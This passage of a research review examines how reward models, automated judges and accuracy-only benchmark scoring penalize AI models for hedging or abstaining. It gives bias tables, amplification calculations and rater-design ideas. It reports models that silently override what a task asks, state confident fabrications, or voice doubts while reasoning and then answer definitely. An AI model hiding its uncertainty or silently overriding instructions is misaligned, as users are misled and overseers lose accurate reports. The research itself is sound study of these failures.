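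An experiment could separate the two by telling raters how accurate a model is overall, but not which of its answers are right. If raters mark down hedges because hedging makes the model seem incompetent, the penalty should shrink, since they would already know how competent it is. If they are using confidence to guess whether a particular answer is right, most of the penalty should remain, because they would still have to guess.

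## What reward models and automated judges learn about doubt

Researchers have tested reward models and automated judges by having them score the same answer with and without an admission of doubt. Most give the hedged version a lower score, and some penalize it far more than the people in the studies above did. Training on their scores could therefore teach models to hide doubt even if human raters barely mind it, which makes it hard to say where the bias comes from.

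### Five reward models and one hedge

In the fair test described earlier, a hedge may slightly lower a correct answer's score but should raise a wrong one's. Fein and colleagues ran this test on five reward models with four sets of questions. The table shows how often each model scored a wrong answer higher when the answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think…". An unbiased model should do so more than half the time. The last column shows how much less often the model picked the correct answer over a wrong one when only the correct answer had the hedge.

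| Reward model | Grade-school math | Academic subjects (MMLU) | Questions with plausible wrong answers | Mixed reasoning tasks | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% | 9.4 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% | 30.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% | 22.6 |
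| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 27.1 |

All five models preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged correct one overall, and accuracy was above 50% in only one of the twenty results. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. On the math questions, every model scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. Skywork Llama 8B, one of the worst performers here, was at the top of a public leaderboard for reward models when Fein and colleagues wrote. The OpenAssistant model lost the least accuracy, but its accuracy was low to begin with. In a related test on math answers without hedges, it picked the correct one only 49.5% of the time.

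The three Skywork reward models' preference for unhedged answers had little to do with whether they could identify the correct answer. A reward model, like a human rater, could reasonably treat a hedge as a sign of error, but then the hedge should matter less when the model already gives the answer a low score. Fein and colleagues checked this by separating the questions that each model ranked correctly without hedges from those it got wrong. On questions they ranked correctly, the Skywork models preferred the plain version of the correct answer between 91% and 100% of the time, depending on the question set. On questions they got wrong, they still preferred it between 79% and 100% of the time.

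The AllenAI model did much better on the questions with plausible wrong answers. There it preferred the plain version of the correct answer 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 23.5% of the time when it had not. This is close to what a developer would want, because the model favored doubt about answers it had scored poorly. It did not do this on the other three sets, so the ability seems fragile.

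In another test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model should favor "high" mainly on questions it can answer. The correlation between the favored label and the model's accuracy was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the OpenAssistant model.

The main weakness of the hedging test is that it attached a single phrase to short, exam-style answers. The models may react differently to a doubt specific to the question, or to one uncertain claim in a long response.

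### Earlier tests

In their older study, Zhou and colleagues also tested the OpenAssistant model and examined the datasets behind it. On questions about capital cities, the model scored plain openings at 4.03 on average, openings with words of certainty at 0.82, and openings with words of doubt at −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful openings means the plain one would win 99.7% of the time.

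That figure probably exaggerates the penalty. The responses Zhou and colleagues describe were only openings, such as "I think it's", with no city after them, but reward models learn from whole responses. When Fein and colleagues gave the same model complete answers, the hedged version of a wrong answer still won 27% to 39% of the time. Both tests show a penalty for hedging, but the second is a much better guide to what the model would do in training.

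In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to responses without changing the wording. They used pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, each with a known better response. Each response got either a high score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3), and an instruction explained the scale. The reward model consistently preferred the high-confidence copy of an otherwise identical response, whether that response was the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse response had the high score and the better one had the low score, the reward model chose the worse response much more often than it did without scores.

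Leng and colleagues got similar results from a model trained by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Researchers can calculate such a model's implicit reward from how much training raised or lowered the probability of a response. Dropping the separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem. But a number on a scale is an unusual way to express doubt, and the scores were random, so these results show a bias toward stated confidence more than a reaction to ordinary hedging.

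### Judges that have the answer key

Human annotators showed almost no bias against hedged answers when they could see the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested five automated judges that could also see the correct answer, and most still marked hedged answers down. The table shows how the judges' accuracy changed when the researchers added words of doubt to correct answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

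| Judge | GPT-4's correct answers: plain → hedged | Bing's correct answers: plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 92.4% → 66.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 77.6% → 75.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 87.6% → 86.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 88.9% → 82.3% |

As a judge, Llama 3 8B rejected about half of GPT-4's correct answers when hedges were added. On the same answers, GPT-4o's score fell 19 points while the older GPT-4 Turbo's rose slightly, so newer judges don't always handle hedging better.

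These figures cover only correct answers, and a judge that rejects more answers also catches more wrong ones. With both kinds of answer included, hedging lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points and Llama 3 8B's by about 26, compared with 0.3 for the human annotators. The idea that judges use tone as a substitute for checking fits the human results fairly well, but it doesn't fit GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o had the answer key and didn't need a substitute. Some of its errors may be more understandable, because a few of the hedges are strong enough to read as abstentions.

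In a second test, the judges had no answer key and chose between a correct and an incorrect response to the same instruction. GPT-4o was much steadier here, choosing correctly 93.3% of the time when neither response had a hedge and 88.3% when only the correct one did. Llama 3 8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, so it chose the wrong response more than half the time. When both responses had hedges, the accuracy of all five judges stayed within four percentage points of their accuracy without hedges. A judge's bias therefore does the most harm when only one of two competing models expresses doubt, as would often happen with an unusually candid model.

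The same researchers showed how this can distort a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. When they added hedges to GPT-4o's responses without changing the substance, it won only 22.8%. The hedges lowered its Bradley–Terry score by about 1.57 points. Llama 3 70B had lost at most 3 points of accuracy when it had an answer key, so the key seems to matter for some judges, as it does for people. The comparison is somewhat artificial, though, because a real model would hedge only some of its responses.

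Automated judges also penalize hedging by people. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models evaluating job interviews gave hedged answers an average score of 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, and every model tested favored the confident answers. An employer may have some reason to prefer a confident candidate, so these scores are weaker evidence of a mistake than a correct answer marked wrong would be.

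### Newer judges

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested more recent judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. They started from pairs of responses that people had already ranked. A language model then rewrote the worse response to sound more assertive and the better one to sound less assertive, changing the content as little as possible. The researchers counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting.

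Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 5.9% of its correct verdicts, and Kimi K2, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 lost between 9.0% and 11.6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 35.3%. Four smaller models trained specifically as judges lost between 26.3% and 68.4%. Their specialized training offered no protection and may have taught them to rely on tone.

The true effect on the best judges could be smaller than these numbers suggest, because rewriting changes some verdicts at random. Across all twelve biases in the study, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 wrong ones became right. The effect could also be larger, because the researchers kept only rewritten pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro still ranked the way humans originally had. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had spoiled the better response, but also any in which the assertive tone had led Gemini to the wrong choice, and those pairs might have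 misled similar judges too.

The study also tested two of the Skywork reward models that did badly in Fein and colleagues' test. This time they lost only 6.3% and 7.0% of their correct verdicts. One likely reason is that the less assertive response didn't have to admit any doubt, and the responses in each pair often differed in many ways besides tone. Fein and colleagues compared short answers that differed in one fact and one hedge, so the hedge could easily decide the result. A reward model may therefore judge ordinary conversation well despite differences in tone, but still give a factual answer a lower score for including "I'm not sure".

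All the judges in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Among them, larger general-purpose models seem less easily swayed by tone, but GPT-4o's result with the answer key is a good reason to test each new judge instead of assuming that it has improved.

### Refusals and vague answers

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared the votes of Chatbot Arena users with verdicts from GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The automated judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favorably than users did, but Pasch found no such difference for technical refusals, the category closest to abstention. Developers who replace human voters with these judges would reduce the penalty for declining a harmful request but probably keep the penalty for saying "I can't answer because I don't have the data".

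One explanation is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model acting as judge rates an ethical refusal as good behavior. Developers may have done less to train models to abstain when unsure, though that is speculation.

Reward models can also overrate answers that commit to very little. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers, mostly to questions about language-processing research, to make them vaguer. They then compared four reward models' preferences on each pair with the majority view of three people. For vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from the majority view more than half the time, and the models scored vague answers higher far more often than people preferred them. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as judges, also favored vague answers more often than people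 did.

Vagueness in this study means making many general claims in place of a few specific ones. For example, the vague answer to a question about the benefits of exercise is that it "supports health, and enhances well-being", with no hint that the model is unsure. The result is therefore not clear evidence against a candor penalty. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalize vague claims less because such claims are harder to prove false.

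Together, the two biases give a model a third option besides guessing and admitting doubt, which is to answer vaguely. Asked when jelly beans became associated with Easter, a model that leans toward the 1930s but is unsure could give the decade with a hedge and lose points, or state it plainly and risk being wrong. It could also write that the custom "developed over time as candy became more popular", which is hard to fault but gives the reader almost no information. If training favors vague answers, counting hedges and wrong answers would miss much of the damage. None of these studies compared all three options directly, so we don't know how often training has this effect.

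### How a small penalty can grow

Under the training formula from the first section, the best possible model multiplies the starting odds by e^(gap/β), and a larger β holds it closer to its starting behavior. Suppose that hedged answers win 45.5% of comparisons with plain answers that are otherwise equal, and that a model hedges 30% of the time before training. With a β of 0.05, the calculation runs as follows:

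- The reward gap is ln(0.545 / 0.455), or about 0.18.
- Training divides the odds of hedging by e^(0.18/0.05), or about 37.
- The starting odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43, so the new odds are about 0.012.
- The model now hedges about 1% of the time.

A preference that raters would hardly notice in themselves has nearly eliminated hedging, because training maximizes the score rather than reproducing the split in raters' preferences. If unhedged answers score even slightly higher, only the penalty for moving away from its starting behavior keeps the model from always choosing them.

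The 30% and the β of 0.05 are assumptions. The 45.5% is the larger of the two possible readings of the counts by Zhou and colleagues, which did not hold correctness equal. On the smaller reading, hedged answers win about 47.8% of the time. The result depends heavily on these choices:

| Hedged answers win | Reward gap | Hedging after training, β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.5% | 0.18 | 1% | 7% | 23% |
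| 47.8% | 0.09 | 7% | 15% | 27% |

The calculation also assumes that the reward model copies the raters' preference exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that every answer has the same 30% chance of a hedge. A model that always hedges on some questions and never on others would not change under this formula, because training can only shift the balance between responses that the model sometimes gives.

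A strong restraint on training helps less if the reward model exaggerates the penalty. If the gap were 1.57, as the reversed ranking of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo implies, hedging would fall from 30% to about 2% even with a β of 0.5.

### Models before and after preference training

If reward models discourage expressions of doubt, language models should hedge less after preference training. Zhou and colleagues found roughly this in three versions of GPT-3. The original model and a version trained to imitate example responses used words of doubt more often than words of certainty, while the version trained with RLHF did the reverse. Llama 2's chat models differed from their base models in the same way, but they had gone through both imitation training and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

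Leng and colleagues made a closer comparison, between preference-trained models and the fine-tuned versions they started from. They asked the models multiple-choice common-sense questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were fairly spread out before preference training and bunched near the top afterwards. In their own experiments on six datasets, ordinary RLHF generally made models more accurate but less well calibrated, so the extra confidence was not just a result of knowing more.

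However, the prompts in that ordinary RLHF run did not ask for confidence ratings. The reward model's bias toward high ratings therefore had little direct effect, and the overconfidence must have come largely from something else, perhaps a general reward for sounding sure. Models trained with a corrected reward were better calibrated, which suggests that the bias does matter, though it is probably not the only cause.

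Other studies measure the probabilities a model assigns to its words. These are related to doubt, but a model can assign a low probability to an answer and still state it without hedging. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their finished versions on 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers with an average word probability of at least 95% made up between 0.2% and 0.5% of the base models' responses, and between 2.5% and 9.3% of the finished models' responses. The finished models also made more errors overall, but the difference was far too small to explain a tenfold increase.

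Part of the increase came from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three finished models the same bare prompts as the base models, near-certain errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. The exact multiples are unreliable, since the paper reports a 35-fold increase for one Qwen model in its main comparison but only a 10-fold increase in the test of formats. Still, near-certain errors increased in every comparison.

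A developer who looked for doubt by checking whether repeated answers disagree would also miss most of these errors. The researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that a finished model had got wrong with near-certainty, and for 68.4% of the errors the same false name came back.

Preference training causes only part of these changes. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) followed one model through its training and measured its entropy, which is lower when the model concentrates probability on fewer possible next words. Average entropy fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after fine-tuning on example responses, and to 0.776 after DPO, so DPO accounted for about 70% of the fall. Lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean more confidence about facts, since it may partly reflect a more uniform style.

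*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined a related problem, models overriding what a task asks for without telling the user. Fine-tuning on examples produced roughly 40–45% of the final effect in a controlled run, and DPO contributed more than any other single stage. In one large model, tested on safety-related material, silent reversals rose from 6.2% of responses to 46.9% after DPO. Visible hedging also rose slightly, from 2.3% to 4.9%, though a simple penalty on candor would predict a fall. Preference training can evidently make a model less open without making it hedge less.

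A bad reward also doesn't always do measurable damage. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and a bonus of up to 0.5 for words of certainty. After 750 training steps, calibration error on multiple-choice questions had risen only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). With β at 0.1, the full bonus alone would multiply the odds of a certain-sounding response by about 150 at the optimum. Sahoo measured the probabilities of the answer options, not the model's wording, so the wording may have changed more. The model had also resisted the planted answers before training, and the training was short. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the amplification example as a forecast.

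### Whose bias is it?

Reward models can exaggerate patterns in their training data, so the results of Fein and colleagues don't by themselves show that people punish doubt. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train their reward models. When only one response used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, which is about as far from an even split as the 45.5% figure for hedges. Yet in the rewritten pairs, the reward models' choices about jargon differed from people's more than half the time. Averaged over five features, including vagueness and jargon, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

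Many of the labels may not come from people, either. The dataset behind the OpenAssistant model is apparently synthetic, and the collection that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied includes OffsetBias, whose developers built its pairs around known kinds of error, according to Zhou, Huang and colleagues. The "preferred" response in such a pair may be the one the developers designed to be better. Where an automated judge supplies the label, a reward model trained on it can pick up the judge's bias against hedging, and EMBER suggests that this bias can be much stronger than the human one. Fein and colleagues tested finished reward models and did not trace the penalty back to particular labels.

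Even a reward model trained only on human labels could penalize hedging when the raters don't dislike doubt. In the earlier calculation, a rater who cared only about correctness chose hedged answers about 38% of the time, because they were wrong more often. A reward model that can't check the facts would learn from these choices to associate hedges with bad answers, and would score hedged answers about 0.5 lower. It would also penalize hedges in correct answers and hedges that improve wrong ones. The next model, trained on these scores, would learn to hide its doubts.

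The training method may itself add overconfidence. Huang and colleagues argue mathematically that standard preference training keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses, even when the model has no factual basis for choosing between them. A model could therefore become more confident in its answers even if raters and reward models did not react to hedging.

Researchers could separate these causes by having people and an automated judge label the same pairs of responses, with hedges spread equally over correct and wrong answers. They would train one reward model on each set of labels, then test both the way Fein and colleagues did. If only the model trained on the judge's labels penalized hedges, the penalty would come from those labels. If neither model did, the penalty in current reward models would more likely come from data in which hedged answers really are worse.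 If the model trained on human labels penalized hedges, that would be the best evidence so far that people's own reactions to doubt end up in the reward, provided the penalty matched how often those people had chosen the unhedged answer.

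## How accuracy-only scoring adds to the penalty

Models could learn to guess even if every rater welcomed "I don't know". Developers test models, and often train them, on questions with known answers. Automatic scoring gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is a main reason why models still guess after developers have tried to train them not to.

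### Why guessing wins

Kalai and colleagues compare a model to a student taking an exam that deducts nothing for mistakes. A blank scores zero, so the student may as well guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives the example of being asked for a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing has the higher expected score on any question graded this way, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers, because at least one answer always has some chance of being right.

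This explains why models guess when they lack the facts, but not why they lack them. Kalai and colleagues trace the missing facts to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, before raters or tests are involved. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

OpenAI acknowledges that tests "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that test scores have an indirect effect because developers use them to choose data, methods and models. The researchers surveyed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, language models grade responses from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't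 help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors. An abstention could therefore score below a fabrication, as it did with participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

The same researchers tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with and without an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should make its best guess.

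| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction to guess, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini overtook it when told to guess. Only about one in ten of GPT-5-mini's extra answers was right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it couldn't answer, which is good judgment that accuracy-only scoring penalizes.

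### What a wrong answer has to cost

Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

p > L / (1 + L)

When L is zero, any chance of being right is enough. The last column shows the expected score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

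| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer when a mistake costs one point and abstain when it costs three. (The 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 paper.)

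Even a small deduction for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. On the SimpleQA results without the instruction, GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini once the deduction exceeds about 0.08 points per wrong answer. With a deduction of one point, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and abstain elsewhere. In the 2026 paper, they tested the idea with a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error carried a one-point penalty. Developers who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the question stated the scoring, the method helped all four models at every penalty, including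 zero. The result at zero slightly overstates the benefit, because the researchers replaced abstaining with choosing the better answer in that case.

Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by never answering. The researchers concede that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

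### Training without a rater

Accuracy-only scoring affects a model more directly when developers use it as the training reward. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks each answer, typically to a math or coding problem, and no person or reward model judges how the answer sounds.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how training affects abstention on more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. One gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but leaves out the dog's weight. The researchers tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In most categories, abstention improved as the model imitated example responses and then trained on preference data, but it fell after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The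 main exception was questions with missing details, like the one about the dog, where abstention had already dropped sharply during the imitation stage.

This result fits poorly with the view that preference training makes models hide doubt, since here it mostly did the opposite. But Tülu 3's preference labels came largely from an automated judge, so the result is weak evidence about human raters. *AbstentionBench* also counts caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstention, so it doesn't separate hedged answers from a plain "I don't know".

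Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning before answering, with the models they came from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and did worse even on math and science. They often wrote down doubts while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models can recognize internally that a problem has no solution, but fail to say so. The 24% drop is weaker evidence about RLVR than it looks, because both models learned by imitating another model's reasoning. They may have copied a habit of always answering without receiving a right-or-wrong reward.

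Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested the causal link in *Honesty over Accuracy* by training copies of one small model on logic puzzles, with a prompt that always allowed "I don't know". The only deliberate difference between the copies was the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5 points, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. No rater was involved, so the scoring rule alone can produce or remove the habit of guessing.

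Changing the instructions seems to have less effect than changing the reward. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models the penalty for a wrong answer, and the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the penalty was 100 points. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA did abstain more as the stakes rose. One possible reason is that SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts, while Mohamadi and colleagues used math, medical and science problems. Models may detect a missing fact, such as a date, more easily than an error in their reasoning.

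### A different kind of penalty

Accuracy-only scoring is more like a bonus scheme that pays only for closed deals than a manager who dislikes bad news. It also affects different responses than the rater penalty does.

| Comparison | Rater who can't check the answer | Program that checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Believable wrong answer against an abstention | Wrong answer often scores higher | Both score zero |
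| Correct answer with a hedge against the same answer without one | Hedged answer may score lower | Both score one |
| Effect of supplying the correct answer | Penalty may shrink | None, because the program already has it |

The first row affects which questions teach a model to guess. In GRPO, a common method for this kind of training, the model writes several responses to a question and learns from the differences in their scores. He, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that a group of responses with identical scores provides no reward signal. If the model has no chance on a question, its guesses and abstentions all score zero, and training favors neither. The pressure to guess must come from questions where some guesses succeed, and it presumably spreads to the hopeless ones. When raters do the scoring, the pressure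 can be strongest on the hopeless questions, because a fabrication can outscore an abstention if nobody can check it.

Given the second row, accuracy-only scoring explains missing abstentions better than missing hedges. A program that reads only the final answer gives the same score whether or not "I'm not sure" comes before it, so a model has no reason to hedge or to stop hedging. This changes when a language model does the grading, since GPT-4o marked down hedged correct answers even when it had the answer key.

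### Separating the two in one training run

Researchers could look for both sources in a single training run by saving a copy of the model before and after each stage, as Tülu 3's developers did. They would ask every copy the same questions and count abstentions and hedged answers separately. If raters are the source, abstentions and hedged answers should both become rarer during preference training. If accuracy-only scoring is the source, abstentions should become rarer during RLVR, but hedging should change little among answers that are equally likely to be right.

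Each stage changes many things at once, so the researchers should also split the training run into branches that start from the same saved copy of the model. One branch could have no penalty for wrong answers, while another deducts one point for each. They could split the preference stage in the same way, with one branch using all the raters' choices and the other leaving out pairs where only one response admits doubt. If the model keeps admitting doubt only in the branch without those pairs, the raters' choices were responsible for the loss in the other.

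People would have to provide the labels, because otherwise the experiment would test an automated judge. The researchers would also need to choose their settings in advance. If they kept the most accurate copy instead, accuracy-only scoring would influence the preference stage too.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge that measures guessing directly. Of the questions that a model did not answer correctly, it reports the share that the model got wrong, as opposed to abstaining or answering in part. Artificial Analysis calls this the "hallucination rate". In fall 2026 it ran from 4% to 59% among leading models:

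| Model | Guessed when it didn't have the right answer |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Command A+ | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |

The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the L = 1 case above. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with the guessing rates, those scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus would have ranked above Carbon on accuracy alone.

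A low rate isn't always a good result. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy is not among the three highest, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for the most accurate model. It may lack the knowledge to answer more, or it may be abstaining on questions it could have answered.

The rates have also changed quickly. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports earlier rates of 88% and 85% for Google's models and 51% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 92%, and GPT-6 Astra then brought the rate back to 51% without losing accuracy. These differences are large, but small ones over time mean little because the test dropped its easiest questions in October 2026 and the effort settings vary.

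Better scoring may have helped. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in its overall index and gives not guessing another 5%. With Carbon's figures, those weights make a guess worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above roughly 58%. But the index already counted guessing when GPT-5.1 was at 51%, and a later OpenAI model still reached 92%.

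Hedging looks worse, at least in the five open-weight models tested in *Wrong with Confidence*, a November 2026 study. The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% to 82.5% by model. The researchers asked 142 questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models answered 98.3% of the full questions, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. When the detail was missing, they asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Only 5.7% of those guesses mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. The study counts a plain statement as unhedged. The researchers collected the answers in May 2026 and didn't test the leading commercial models.

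If preference training or accuracy-only scoring made guessing unavoidable, a leading model could hardly have a rate of 4%. DeVilling's claim that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of RLHF is therefore too strong, at least for cases where a model guesses instead of abstaining. The low rates are weaker evidence about hedging, because the test counts a hedged wrong answer as wrong.

Differences between models don't show where the pressure to guess comes from. A developer could lower the rate by changing what raters reward, penalizing wrong answers in training, or adding examples of abstention, and the finished model might score the same in each case. Models also differ in what they know and how well they recognize the limits of their knowledge, so two developers with identical raters and scoring could still end up with very different rates.

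## Rater instructions and forms that protect candid answers

Developers can try to remove the candor penalty before it reaches the reward model by changing what they tell raters, what raters can look up, and which judgments raters can record. Many of these ideas are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. The most obvious one is to instruct raters to give credit for admitted doubt, and no published controlled test has compared the scores of raters who get that instruction with the scores of raters who don't.

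| What raters get | Cause of the penalty it addresses | Controlled test of its effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking of outcomes | Unmet need for an answer | None |
| Written priorities, such as truth before helpfulness | Unmet need | None |
| Separate scores for accuracy and helpfulness | Unmet need | None |
| The correct answer, or time and tools to find it | Costly checking | Partial, for judgments of correctness |
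| An expert's list of what to credit | Unmet need and perceived incompetence | None |
| Training with feedback | Costly checking and perceived incompetence | None |
| A way to say "I can't judge this" | Costly checking | None |

None of these designs deals with threat, which seems the least likely cause among raters anyway.

### A ranking of outcomes

OpenAI publishes a description of how it wants its models to behave, called the Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes of answering a question, and OpenAI (2025) kept the ranking in the version of October 2025:

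confident and right > hedged and right > no answer > hedged and wrong > confident and wrong

This is the order Fein and colleagues set out for an unbiased scorer, with abstention added in the middle. The position of "no answer" matters most because participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment put it last, below believable false answers.

OpenAI gives only the order. To see what it implies, suppose that the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.6 and −1. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected values are:

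- confident answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- hedged answer: 0.8p − 0.6(1 − p) = 1.4p − 0.6
- no answer: 0

Hedging scores higher than abstaining when 1.4p is more than 0.6, so when p, the chance of being right, is above 43%. Answering confidently scores higher than hedging when 2p − 1 is more than 1.4p − 0.6, so when p is above 67%.

| Chance of being right | Confident | Hedged | No answer | Best choice |
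|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.40 | −0.18 | 0 | No answer |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0 | Hedged |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0 | Confident |

Ranking the scores correctly doesn't guarantee that hedging is ever worthwhile. If a hedged wrong answer loses 0.9 points instead of 0.6, the ranking is unchanged, but the model should now abstain when its confidence is below 50% and answer confidently when it is above. When a confident answer scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, hedging is worthwhile only if a hedged right answer gains more points than a hedged wrong one loses.

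Pairwise comparisons cause the same problem, as they did with the overconfident stock adviser. On questions where the model is right 60% of the time, raters who know the truth and apply the ranking perfectly will prefer the confident version of an answer to the hedged one 60% of the time. Yet in the example above, hedging is the better choice at 60%, worth 0.24 against 0.20 for the confident answer. On questions where the model is right less than half the time, abstentions win most of their comparisons. The hedged answer is never the most preferred of the three, whatever the model's accuracy. Developers who want to reward hedging would have to record how good each outcome is, not just which response won.

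### Raters who don't know the truth

In the Pennsylvania example, the rater sees "State College", the same answer with "I'm not sure", and "I don't know". If State College were the capital, the ranking would put them in that order. It isn't, so the correct order is the reverse. A rater who doesn't know the capital can't apply the ranking, because they can't tell which order is correct.

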